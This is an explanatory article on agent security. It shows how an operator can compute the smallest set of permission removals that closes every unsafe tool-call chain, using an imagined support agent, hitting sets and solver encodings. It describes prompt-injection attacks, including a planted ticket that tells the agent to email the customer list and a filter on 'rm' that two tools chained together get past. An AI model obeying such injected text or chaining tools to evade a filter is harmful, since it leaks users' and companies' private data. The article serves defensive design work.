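# Finding the smallest permission changes that close every unsafe path in an AI agent's tools

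## What is an unsafe path through an agent's tools?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine, a file reader or an email client, and has a name, a description and a list of arguments. In each pass of the loop, the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and the result of any call feeds into the next pass (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*). Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that lets an operator plug in tools written by strangers. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, collected 10,121 MCP servers, which offer 90,200 tools in total.

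A permission lets an agent call a tool, sometimes only with certain arguments, recipients or data. An unsafe path is a sequence of permitted tool calls that ends in an outcome the operator has forbidden, such as a confidential file reaching a stranger's inbox. Each call may be harmless on its own. An operator can close unsafe paths by removing or narrowing permissions, but each change may also prevent the agent from doing some of its legitimate work. The goal is therefore to find the smallest set of changes that closes every unsafe path.

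### Prompt injection

Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, including web pages, incoming email and support tickets. Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in that text, which the agent may follow as if its user had given them. Willison (2025), who coined the term, gives an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* of a web page with a sentence telling the agent to fetch the user's private data and email it to an attacker. If the user asks for a summary of that page, the agent may send the data.

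The weakness lies in how language models process text. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form field. Programmers fixed SQL injection by separating commands from data, so that the database can't run what a visitor typed. A language model has no such separation because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks nobody may ever fully eliminate prompt injection. The practical advice is to assume that some injections will succeed, and to judge the harm as if the attacker could call the agent's tools directly. Operators who follow this advice limit the harm through the permissions they control, because nobody can guarantee the model's judgment.

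Evidence from 2026 supports the pessimism. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The security company Gray Swan, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and the major model developers, runs a recurring public competition in which participants try to make frontier models leak private data, destroy data or move money. It held rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 56 adversarial tasks, some of which involved injection. Without an added defense, the attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model.

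### Least privilege, and what a line-by-line review misses

Least privilege is computer security's standard answer to components that nobody can fully trust. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it among eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko's lecture slides on computer security, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original page. People usually remember the first reason given there, which is that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. Another reason given there, which matters more for agents, is that fewer privileges mean fewer potential interactions among privileged programs, and so fewer unintended uses of privilege.

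In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that a chain of permissions can be unsafe even when every permission in it looks innocuous. Reviewers often check permissions one at a time, asking whether the job needs each one and whether it looks dangerous, and Parisel argues that this procedure therefore fails for agents. Zha and colleagues describe an example in which a server has two tools. One runs shell commands but refuses any command containing a forbidden word such as "rm", which deletes files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker uses the file writer to save a script containing the deletion, then asks the command tool to run the script. The command that runs the script contains no forbidden word, so it passes the check and the script deletes the files. A reviewer could read the complete source code of both tools and find no link between them, because neither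 calls the other and the link exists only when a model or a user invokes them in that order.

The same structure appears in ordinary office work. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarizes both together and emails the summary to a distribution list. The operator authorized each call, but the salary data still leaves the company. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes an agent that searches for a software patch, downloads it, saves it as a script and runs it, which is a reasonable way to apply a patch unless the search result came from an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) identifies the same risk in any system that lets an agent sequence its calls but checks each tool's policy in isolation, so the risk is not specific to MCP.

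Zha and colleagues measured how much a tool-by-tool check misses. Their scanner draws a graph of the tools on one server, with an edge wherever one tool's output or side effect could feed or enable another. It then searches for chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. Across the whole collection, it produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned chains. The 31% is a share of the scanner's reports, not an estimate of how many servers are vulnerable. The researchers tested the reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand in an isolated machine and confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports. When they repeated the 19 attacks using only the last tool of each chain, from the same starting state and with the same attacker privileges, none caused the harm. Three existing scanners that examine tools one at a time reported no chains on the same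 servers.

The 19 cases came from only nine servers, which is a small sample. The search also covered only chains within a single server, so it left out those that run across tools from different suppliers, the situation that worries Willison most.

### A support agent with five permissions

Willison's rule of thumb for data theft is that three ingredients together are enough: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. He calls the combination the lethal trifecta. It yields a small example, an imaginary agent that works for a company's support desk. It holds five permissions:

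- *t*: read the public tickets that customers file
- *w*: read stored web pages
- *f*: read internal files
- *e*: send email to any address
- *p*: publish pages on the company's website

Anyone can write a ticket or a web page, so *t* and *w* expose the agent to untrusted text. Only *f* reaches private data. Both *e* and *p* are outlets.

In this example, the web pages are stored copies, so reading one sends nothing out. If the pages were live, *w* would be an outlet too, because a request for a web address can carry stolen data inside the address. The email permission allows sending but not reading, because an inbox is another place where strangers can leave instructions. Outsiders cannot write to the internal files. The forbidden outcome is a leak that an outsider directs.

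An agent can leak private information without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for its user's medical appointment, then mentions the nature of the appointment in an email to coworkers. An operator who also wanted to rule out such mistakes would have to treat *f* and *e* as dangerous even without untrusted text.

Out of every 100 tasks, the support agent's work divides as follows.

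| Task | Permissions used | Tasks per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort tickets | *t* | 40 |
| Answer staff questions from internal files | *f* | 25 |
| Reply to a ticket by email | *t*, *e* | 15 |
| Research on stored web pages | *w* | 10 |
| Publish a report drawn from files | *f*, *p* | 5 |
| Email a file to a client | *f*, *e* | 5 |

An attacker can use a single ticket to file a complaint that ends with a request to look up the current customer list and send it to a given address. The agent reads the ticket (*t*), opens the file (*f*) and sends the email (*e*). The attacker could also plant the request in a web page (*w*) instead of a ticket, or ask the agent to publish the list (*p*) instead of emailing it. Four combinations of permissions therefore open an unsafe path: *tfe*, *tfp*, *wfe* and *wfp*. Each is a minimal unsafe set, meaning that its permissions together open an unsafe path and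 removing any one of them closes that path.

The danger comes from one agent holding the permissions for all six kinds of task all the time, even though no single kind of task uses a dangerous combination. Reviewing the five permissions one by one and removing the unused ones would remove nothing, because each serves some task. Reviewing them in pairs would not reveal the danger either, because all ten pairs are safe.

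### Capability hypergraphs and closure

A person can find the dangerous combinations among five permissions by eye, but a deployment with fifty tools needs a procedure. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) provides one based on the capability hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, each arrow runs from one node to another, so it can show only that having *x* is enough to get *y*. In a directed hypergraph, an arrow can start from several nodes at once.

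Formally, a capability hypergraph consists of a finite set *V* of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule is a pair (*S*, *T*), where *S* and *T* are sets of capabilities with no member in common. The rule fires when everything in *S* is present, and adds everything in *T*. A capability here is either a permission or a condition that using permissions can bring about.

The support agent needs four such conditions. Let *U* mean that untrusted text has reached the model, *D* that private data has reached it, *O* that it has an outlet, and *L* that a leak has happened. Six rules connect them to the permissions:

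- *t* → *U*
- *w* → *U*
- *f* → *D*
- *e* → *O*
- *p* → *O*
- *U*, *D*, *O* → *L*

The closure of a set of permissions *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the agent can reach from *A*. More exactly, it is the smallest set that contains *A* and to which no rule can add anything. The computation starts with C₀ = *A*. Each round applies every rule whose inputs are all in the current set Cᵢ and adds the outputs to form Cᵢ₊₁. The computation stops when a round adds nothing. It always stops, because each round before the last adds at least one capability and *V* is finite. *A* is safe when cl(*A*) contains no member of *F*, the set of forbidden capabilities, which here contains only *L*.

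| Starting permissions | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*, *f*, *e* | *U*, *D*, *O* | *L* | unsafe |
| *f*, *e*, *p* | *D*, *O* | nothing | safe |
| *t*, *w*, *e*, *p* | *U*, *O* | nothing | safe |
| all five | *U*, *D*, *O* | *L* | unsafe |

We can also use closure to test whether an unsafe set is minimal. Without *t*, the closure of *tfe* lacks *U*; without *f*, it lacks *D*; and without *e*, it lacks *O*. The last rule can't fire in any of these cases, so *tfe* is minimal. The set *twfe* is also unsafe, but it isn't minimal because dropping *w* leaves *tfe*, which is still unsafe. Of the 32 subsets of the five permissions, nine are unsafe. Four of those nine are minimal, and a set is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of those four.

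The computation is fast. A careful implementation gives each rule a counter that starts at the number of its inputs, lowers the counter whenever an input arrives, and fires the rule when the counter reaches zero. For *n* capabilities and *m* rules with at most *k* inputs each, the running time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. The support agent's six rules have eight inputs in total, so the program lowers a counter at most eight times.

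Closure can ignore the order and number of the agent's calls because it treats a capability as permanent once the agent has gained it. This suits an agent that keeps everything it has read in one running context. Spera proves that a sequence of rule firings leads from *A* to a goal exactly when the goal is in cl(*A*), so every unsafe verdict comes with a concrete path. Closure doesn't measure how likely the agent is to take that path. If the rules described the tools correctly, closure would mark every attack in Jiang and colleagues' undefended tests as possible, yet many of those attacks failed because the language model did not follow the attacker's instructions. Possibility is still the right thing to compute for an operator who follows David C's advice and assumes the worst of the language model.

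### Why two safe sets can be unsafe when joined

Suppose one team runs an agent that replies to tickets, with permissions *t* and *e*, and another team runs an agent that answers staff questions, with permission *f*. Each agent is safe on its own and passes a safety check. If someone then merges them into one assistant, the merged agent holds *tfe*, and a stranger can steal files through it.

Spera gives the smallest possible example of this, with two harmless capabilities, one forbidden capability, and one rule that needs both harmless ones to produce the forbidden one. Combining the two harmless capabilities could not create a new danger if every rule led from one capability to one other. Any route to the forbidden capability would then start from a single capability in one of the two original sets, and checking that set would already have found the route. A rule with several inputs can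 take them from different sets, so checking each set separately can miss the route.

Separate agents can still form an unsafe path if they can pass information to each other. Parisel treats two agents as connected when one can write to a place that the other reads, or when they can exchange messages, and notes that even in a one-way delegation, the returned result may influence the agent that delegated. If the ticket agent can ask the file agent a question and email the answer, an attacker can combine their permissions. It therefore makes sense to apply Spera's criterion for groups, which is to pool the agents' permissions and look for a minimal unsafe set among them.

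The abstract of *Safety is Non-Compositional* describes the result as the first formal proof, to the author's knowledge, that safety is non-compositional, but the related-work section says the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Rules of this form are Horn clauses, if-then statements that logicians and database researchers have studied for decades, and security researchers have long known that an attacker can combine privileges. The companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), also calls the connection to Horn clauses classical. The age of the mathematics helps operators because mature algorithms already exist.

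Two of the paper's further theorems conflict with its own definitions. According to the first, the gain in closure from adding capabilities shows diminishing returns (submodularity), which would guarantee that a simple greedy method does well. In the three-capability example, each harmless capability adds one element to an empty closure, but the two together add three. The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, so the theorem is false and can't support the guarantee. According to the second, deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable on standard assumptions. But the test above needs only one closure run for the set itself and one for each permission dropped, or four short runs for *tfe*. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard part, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of permissions.

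Spera examined 900 recorded task runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% of them had at least one dependency that needs several inputs at once. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, where an automated rule inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which has human-verified labels. Two annotators labeled a tenth of the ToolBench runs by hand and agreed well. However, one team processed both datasets, and the paper lists replications on two further benchmarks as pending. The overall figure is good evidence that one-to-one arrows describe agents' work badly. It doesn't show how many agents have a leak, because it also counts ordinary dependencies, such as a price comparison that needs both a flight search and a hotel search.

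### The assumption that removing a permission never opens a path

Giving an agent more permissions never reduces what it can reach. If *A* is a subset of *B*, then cl(*A*) is a subset of cl(*B*). Most of what one can compute about permission repairs depends on this property, called monotonicity. It implies that every subset of a safe set is safe and that removing a permission never opens a path.

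This is a theorem in the hypergraph, because rules fire when their inputs are present and none requires anything to be absent. It is only an assumption about a real deployment, where it can fail, for instance, if the removed tool was a safeguard.

The assumption also limits what an operator may list as forbidden. Doshi and colleagues require their calendar agent to notify every attendee after it changes an event. Removing the agent's email permission would violate that requirement, so the operator cannot list "an attendee is not notified" as a forbidden outcome. The operator must instead list such duties as tasks the agent must still be able to do.

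Where monotonicity holds, the operator of the support agent can ignore the five larger unsafe sets. A correction set is a set of permission changes that closes every unsafe path in the model, and here it only has to break up *tfe*, *tfp*, *wfe* and *wfp*. The operator can then remove more permissions for other reasons without rechecking those four.

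## How is the smallest set of changes that closes every path computed?

To close every unsafe path, the operator of the support agent must remove at least one permission from each of the four minimal unsafe sets, *tfe*, *tfp*, *wfe* and *wfp*. Removing *f*, the right to read internal files, is enough because all four sets contain it. Removing both outlets, *e* and *p*, also works, as does removing both sources of untrusted text, *t* and *w*. Removing only *e* fails because an attacker could still have the agent publish the files.

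A correction set is minimal if dropping any change from it would leave a path open. It is smallest if no other correction set has fewer changes or, where changes are weighted, a lower total weight. The support agent's three minimal correction sets are {*f*}, {*e*, *p*} and {*t*, *w*}. The set {*f*, *e*} also closes every path, but it isn't minimal because *f* alone is enough. Methods for computing these sets come from logic.

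### Clashing statements and their repair

A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of statements about true-or-false variables and looks for values that make all of them true at once. Each statement is a clause, meaning a list of alternatives joined by "or". The list is satisfiable if such values exist. If none exist, the user wants to know which clauses clash and which ones to delete. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) gives the standard definitions for a list *F*:

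- A minimal unsatisfiable subset is an unsatisfiable part of *F* that becomes satisfiable if it loses any clause.
- A correction subset is a part of *F* whose deletion leaves a satisfiable list. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a correction subset.
- A maximal satisfiable subset is a satisfiable part of *F* that becomes unsatisfiable if it gains any other clause of *F*.

Some problems also have background clauses, which nobody may delete. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (Belov and Marques-Silva, 2012) describes this variant, which fits permissions well. For the support agent, the background consists of the six rules (*t* → *U* and so on) and the requirement that *L*, the leak, be false. The deletable clauses are five statements that the agent holds a permission, one each for *t*, *w*, *f*, *e* and *p*. The five statements and the rules imply *L*, which contradicts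 the requirement. A group of permissions contradicts the background exactly when it is unsafe. The minimal unsatisfiable subsets are therefore the minimal unsafe sets, and the minimal correction subsets are the minimal correction sets.

Real permissions are often coarser than this. A single login may open an inbox, a calendar and a file store. Belov and Marques-Silva handle such cases by attaching labels to clauses and allowing only whole labels to be deleted. Deleting a label removes every clause that carries it. They prove that the theorem below still holds in this setting.

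### Reiter's theorem

The link between dangers and repairs goes back to *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987), which is about working out which parts of a faulty machine have failed. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, given the machine's behavior. A diagnosis is a minimal group of components whose failure would explain that behavior. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

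Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it outputs 1 and 0. The minimal conflict sets are {X1, X2}, the two gates that produce the sum digit, and {X1, A2, O1}, the gates that should have produced the carry. X1 is in both sets, so its failure alone would explain both wrong digits. The other two diagnoses are that X2 and A2 both failed, or that X2 and O1 both failed.

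For permissions, unsafe sets replace conflict sets, and minimal correction sets replace diagnoses. Let *H* be the set of permissions that the operator removes.

1. Suppose *H* contains no member of some minimal unsafe set. The agent then still holds that whole set. Holding further permissions can't make an unsafe set safe, so a path remains open and *H* is not a correction set. Every correction set is therefore a hitting set of the minimal unsafe sets.
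2. Suppose *H* is not a correction set. The permissions that the agent keeps are then unsafe. Drop them one at a time for as long as the rest stays unsafe. This ends at a minimal unsafe set, and *H* contains none of its members. Every hitting set is therefore a correction set.
3. Since the correction sets and the hitting sets are the same sets, the minimal ones are also the same.

The argument depends on monotonicity, so it can fail in a deployment where one of the tools is a safeguard.

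The theorem also works in reverse, so the minimal unsafe sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. A group of permissions is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal correction set. For the support agent, each minimal unsafe set therefore contains *f*, either *e* or *p*, and either *t* or *w*, which gives the original four combinations.

Slaney, in *Set-theoretic duality*, proves the result for any property that a set keeps when it gains members, so it is not specific to machines or permissions, and remarks that "every time it is applied to another problem it is a surprise". Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, apply it to security protocols to find which assumptions a protocol needs, such as a key staying secret. They prove that there is a single minimal answer exactly when every minimal attack has only one assumption that would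 stop it. For permissions, this means that any minimal unsafe set with two or more permissions leaves at least two minimal repairs, so the operator needs some way to choose between them.

Reiter's paper also gave a procedure for listing all the diagnoses. Smith and Wilkerson were among those who found that it can miss some of them, and they published a corrected version. The error doesn't affect the theorem, but an operator who used the original procedure might never see the smallest repair.

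### What each repair leaves and what it costs

After a minimal correction, the agent holds a maximal safe set of permissions. Restoring any removed permission would open an unsafe path, because otherwise the operator would not have needed to remove it. The operator can use the task list to work out which tasks the agent can no longer do after each correction.

| Permissions removed | Permissions left | Tasks lost per 100 |
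|---|---|---|
| *f* | *t*, *w*, *e*, *p* | 25 + 5 + 5 = 35 |
| *e*, *p* | *t*, *w*, *f* | 15 + 5 + 5 = 25 |
| *t*, *w* | *f*, *e*, *p* | 40 + 15 + 10 = 65 |

The repair with the fewest changes therefore loses more tasks than a larger one. Removing *f* takes one change and leaves the agent with four permissions, but the agent can no longer do 35 of every 100 tasks. Removing *e* and *p* takes two changes and leaves only three permissions, but the agent loses only 25 of every 100 tasks.

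Homer and Ou (2009) make the same point about company networks in *SAT-Solving Approaches to Context-Aware Enterprise Network Security Management*. In their example, cutting off internet access to a server for remote workers would block every attack with one change, but it would also lock those workers out. Patching two vulnerable programs takes more changes and would still let an intruder gain a minor privilege, but it protects the important machine without disturbing anyone.

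Every removal in a minimal correction set has a reason, which is a minimal unsafe set that no other removal breaks. If the operator has removed *e* and *p*, for example, and a colleague asks for email back, the operator can point to *tfe*, which would become available again. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) uses such reasons in a program that resolves contradictions between statistical tests. The program removes the contradictions by discarding the set of results with the lowest total penalty, and gives a conflict as the reason for each discarded result. A user who objects can insist on keeping a result or raise the penalty for discarding it, then run the program again. The same procedure would suit a dispute about permissions.

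### Why losses don't simply add up

Adding up the tasks lost by removing each permission alone can overstate the loss from removing several together, because a task that needs two of them is counted twice. The agent loses 55 tasks if only *t* is removed, 10 for *w*, 35 for *f*, 20 for *e* and 5 for *p*. Removing both *t* and *e* loses 60 tasks, rather than the sum of 75, because the 15 email replies to tickets need both permissions. The sums are correct for the three minimal correction sets only because no task uses both *e* and *p*, or both *t* and *w*.

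The sum can also be too low, because some tasks can be completed in more than one way. If the readers of the published reports would accept them by email, removing *p* alone would cause no workflow loss and removing *e* alone would cause a loss of 20, but removing both would cause a loss of 25. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes the same effect among agents that delegate work to each other. If two agents have each authorized a third, the third can keep working until both authorizations are withdrawn. A system that evaluated each withdrawal separately and combined the results would find that no agent had lost anything. A reliable calculation therefore has to measure workflow loss for the whole set of changes together, and keep track of tasks as well as permissions.

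### Encoding the choice for a solver

An integer program does this by minimizing a sum subject to a list of inequalities, using variables that can only be whole numbers. Let *x*(*i*) be 1 if the operator removes permission *i* and 0 otherwise. Let *y*(*j*) be 1 if the agent loses task *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *v*(*j*) be the number of times the task occurs per 100. The program minimizes the sum of *v*(*j*) × *y*(*j*) over all tasks, subject to two kinds of constraint:

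- For each minimal unsafe set, the sum of *x*(*i*) over its members is at least 1.
- For each task *j* and each permission *i* that it uses, *y*(*j*) ≥ *x*(*i*).

The support agent needs four constraints of the first kind, such as *x*(*t*) + *x*(*f*) + *x*(*e*) ≥ 1, and nine of the second. The minimum is 25, reached when *x*(*e*) = *x*(*p*) = 1 and the agent keeps the other three permissions. If any of several grants is enough for a task, each grant needs an extra variable that can be 1 only if the agent keeps every permission in that grant. The task counts as lost only if all of these variables are 0.

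Weighted MaxSAT expresses the same problem as hard clauses, which the solver must satisfy, and soft clauses, which it may violate and which each have a weight. The variables *t*, *f* and *e* are each true if the agent keeps that permission, and the hard clause "not *t*, or not *f*, or not *e*" rules out the combination *tfe*. Each task also gets a variable that is true if the agent can still do the task. Further hard clauses tie that variable to the permissions the task uses, and a soft clause, weighted by the task's frequency, is violated if the variable is false. The solver satisfies all the hard clauses while minimizing the total weight of the soft clauses it violates.

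In both encodings, at least one of the answers that lose the least work is a minimal correction set, because removing extra permissions never brings a task back. There may be ties if the repair leaves a permission that no surviving task uses, since the operator can remove that permission too without losing more work.

### When a mandatory task is itself unsafe

The operator can require some tasks by making their clauses hard. Suppose the support agent must also answer billing tickets by looking up the customer's account in the internal files and emailing the result. This task needs *t*, *f* and *e*. The hard clauses now both require and forbid the agent to keep all three permissions.

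The solver reports that the problem is unsatisfiable and can return an unsatisfiable core, a group of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together. Here the core would contain the clause that requires the billing task, the clauses that list the three permissions it needs, and the ban on *tfe*. Removing permissions cannot satisfy both the requirement and the ban, so the operator must give up one of them or look for a milder change than removal. If the operator had given the task a very high weight instead of requiring it, the solver would have returned a policy that drops the task.

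Mandatory tasks can also clash even if each is safe on its own. For example, the agent may have to both answer staff questions (*f*) and reply to tickets by email (*t* and *e*).

Homer and Ou use cores so that administrators don't have to assign weights to everything in advance. Their tool shows the administrator a group of conflicting requirements and asks which one to relax. It records the answer as a priority for later conflicts and repeats the process until a solution exists. One drawback is that the final configuration may depend on the order in which conflicts come up.

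### The easy case: minimum cut

If each permission opens one edge of an ordinary graph, the correction set with the lowest total weight is a minimum cut, which computers can find quickly even in large graphs. A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from a starting point to an end point, and a minimum cut is the one with the lowest total weight.

The support agent fits this pattern. Its graph has four points in a row. Two parallel edges, *t* and *w*, connect the first point to the second, a single edge, *f*, connects the second to the third, and two parallel edges, *e* and *p*, connect the third to the fourth. Each route from start to end uses one source of untrusted text, the files and one outlet, so the four routes are the four minimal unsafe sets. The leak rule requires all three ingredients together, but the graph can place them in sequence because each permission supplies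 only one.

Each edge is assigned the loss from removing that permission alone: 55 for *t*, 10 for *w*, 35 for *f*, 20 for *e* and 5 for *p*. The standard method treats these losses as pipe capacities and computes how much water can flow from start to end. The maximum is 25, because the last two pipes, *e* and *p*, carry at most 20 and 5. Any cut must interrupt all of this flow, so no cut can have a loss below 25. Cutting *e* and *p* has a loss of exactly 25, so no other repair has a smaller loss. The method requires that the loss from removing several permissions together equal the sum of their separate losses, which is true for the three minimal correction sets in this example.

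### Why the general problem is hard

The method fails if one permission opens several edges. For example, email and publishing might both depend on the same company login, which the operator can only revoke as a whole. Revoking it loses 25 tasks. A program that assigned a loss of 25 to each outlet edge would count 50 for the two, and would wrongly recommend removing *f*, which loses 35. A simple remedy here is to add an edge with a weight of 25 that every route must cross before it reaches either outlet, and to make the outlet edges themselves impossible to cut.

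Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) prove in *AIRLOCK* that finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard in general, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets in a given list that together contain every element. They draw a separate path for each element and place on it one edge for each set that contains the element. Each set has one corresponding change, which removes all of that set's edges at once. A group of changes closes every path exactly when the corresponding sets contain every element, so a fast method for finding the smallest group would also solve set cover.

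Rules that need several permissions at once cause the same difficulty. If a company forbids certain pairs of permissions, we can draw each permission as a dot and each forbidden pair as a line between two dots. The smallest correction set is the smallest group of dots that touches every line. This is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard. If we instead drew each pair as a route with two edges, a permission in ten pairs would open ten edges.

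Zhan and colleagues also identify an easy case between these extremes, which has two conditions. Each switch must remove only edges that leave a single point, or only edges that enter one. If two switches act at the same point, either the groups of edges they remove must not overlap, or one group must contain the other. Adding extra edges like the one for the shared login then turns the problem into an ordinary minimum cut, which a single flow calculation solves exactly.

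Airlock, a system that contains faults among cooperating agents, uses this result. After an alert about a faulty output, it traces which agents have read the output and computes the smallest set of changes that keeps its effects away from protected actions. Most of Airlock's switches are nested, as the easy case requires. For example, pausing a task stops everything the task could send, including anything a narrower revocation would stop. A login shared by several tasks does not meet this condition. If there are 12 or fewer such exceptions, Airlock tries every combination, which takes at most 4,096 flow calculations. It gives larger problems to an integer-programming solver.

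In one test of Airlock, language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and the researchers corrupted a booking at the planner that directs the other agents. Quarantining every affected agent stopped all wrong actions after the alert but left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The minimum cut also stopped all wrong actions, and the assistant still answered five of the six questions correctly. This supports choosing a repair by how much it disrupts, although Airlock acts during an incident rather than repairing permissions in advance.

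The evidence that an exact optimum is needed is weaker. In the main set of 54 workflow runs, a simple greedy choice of switches preserved as much healthy work in the median run as the exact method did. The weights assigned to revocations were a bigger weakness. The default weight barely correlated with the computing work a revocation destroyed (0.13), while a weight based on the agent's expected remaining work correlated much more strongly (0.7). If the weights are badly chosen, a solver that finds the exact minimum may still recommend a repair that destroys a lot of work.

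### What the greedy method guarantees

The greedy method repeatedly removes the permission with the lowest weight per unsafe set newly closed by its removal. If there are *n* minimal unsafe sets and the weights are additive, the total weight of the removed permissions is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times the lowest possible total. This factor is never more than 1 + ln *n*.

To see why, suppose that *k* unsafe sets are still open and the best correction set has total weight *C*. Its changes together close all *k* sets, so at least one of them has a weight of at most *C*/*k* per open set it closes. The greedy method picks the change with the lowest weight per open set closed, so its choice is also within that limit. Adding these limits as *k* falls from *n* to 1 gives the stated total.

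On the support agent, the method first removes *p*, which costs 5 and closes two sets, or 2.5 per set. The sets *tfe* and *wfe* remain open. Removing *e* would close both for 20, and removing *w* would close one for 10, so they tie at 10 per set. If the method picks *e*, it reaches the best answer, with a total cost of 25. If it picks *w*, it still has to remove *e*, and the total is 35. A final pass that restores unnecessary removals would then restore *w* and bring the total back to 25. Even without that pass, the total is 1.4 times the best cost, within the guaranteed factor of about 2.1 for four sets.

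For 1,000 minimal unsafe sets, the factor is about 7.5, so an operator may lose seven times as much work as necessary. But Zhan and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln *n* unless P = NP. The guarantee also holds only when the losses from individual changes add up, so where tasks have alternative grants, the true loss may exceed that bound.

Simplifying the problem before choosing a method often helps. Slaney deletes a candidate if another has an equal or lower weight and belongs to every set that contains the first. For the support agent, *f* has a lower weight than *t* and belongs to both sets that contain *t*, so the operator can ignore *t*. This leaves *fe*, *fp*, *wfe* and *wfp*. Any repair that breaks the first two also breaks the last two, so only *fe* and *fp* matter. The operator then chooses between *f*, with a weight of 35, and the pair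 *e* and *p*, with a total weight of 25.

### The origins in network security

Network defenders worked on the same problem two decades ago. An attack graph shows every way an intruder could combine small exploits to reach a goal, such as control of a database server. In 2002, Jha, Sheyner and Wing reported in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that security teams drew these graphs by hand. The three researchers generated the graphs automatically and looked for the smallest set of security measures that would make the network safe. They proved that this problem is equivalent to finding a minimum hitting set and gave a greedy algorithm with a guaranteed bound. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing treated the problem as set cover and approximated the answer with textbook algorithms.

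In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues looked for changes to the conditions that exist before an attack begins, such as a running service or an open connection. Defenders control these conditions directly, whereas an intruder may get around a block placed in the middle of an attack. Similarly, an agent's operator controls its permissions, but intermediate conditions, such as untrusted text having reached the model, can arise in several ways.

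In *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs*, Islam explains that earlier methods listed alternative fixes, each of which stops the attack on its own. For the support agent, the alternatives would be removing *f*, removing both *e* and *p*, or removing both *t* and *w*. This list can become very long. For example, twenty unsafe pairs with no permission in common have 2²⁰ minimal correction sets, or more than a million, because the operator can remove either permission in each pair. An optimizing solver looks for the smallest repair without listing all the others.

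Homer and Ou's timings suggest that finding the lowest-cost fix was already practical on 2009 hardware. Their solver took 0.2 seconds or less for a simulated network of 100 machines. For 250 machines, the formula had about 71,000 variables and 73,000 clauses, and the solver took 3 to 6.5 seconds, depending on how the researchers assigned costs. They caution that their simulated networks did not resemble real ones, and that a network with more interdependent settings could take much longer to solve.

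## Can the changes be found without first listing every unsafe path?

The methods so far start from a complete list of minimal unsafe sets, which can be too long to write down. Suppose stolen data must pass through 20 stages to leave a company, and the agent has two tools for each stage. Each minimal unsafe set contains one tool per stage, so the agent's 40 permissions produce 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million. Yet the smallest repair is to remove both tools for any one stage, which takes only two changes.

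An operator can find that repair without the list, because checking one proposed policy is much easier than listing every unsafe path. Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems*, study problems where there are too many sets to list, but a fast program, called an oracle, can check a proposed solution. The oracle either confirms that the solution hits every set or returns one that it misses. One of their examples is deleting the fewest points from a network so that no loop remains. A network can contain exponentially many loops, but a computer can quickly find one that a proposed deletion leaves intact. For the support agent, the closure computation can serve as the oracle.

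### Counterexample-guided repair

A counterexample is a concrete failure that a checker returns to show that a proposed policy is wrong. It can be an unsafe path that is still open, or a necessary task that the policy blocks. Counterexample-guided repair uses each counterexample to improve the next proposal. For unsafe paths, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Find the cheapest set of changes that hits every counterexample on the list. While the list is empty, the cheapest choice is to change nothing.
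3. Apply those changes to the model of the agent and check whether an unsafe path remains.
4. If one remains, add the set of permissions it uses to the list and return to step 2.
5. If none remains, stop. The current changes are the answer.

Step 2 can use the integer program or the MaxSAT encoding from the previous section, with constraints for only the unsafe sets found so far. Both encodings already include the tasks, so the checker only has to look for unsafe paths.

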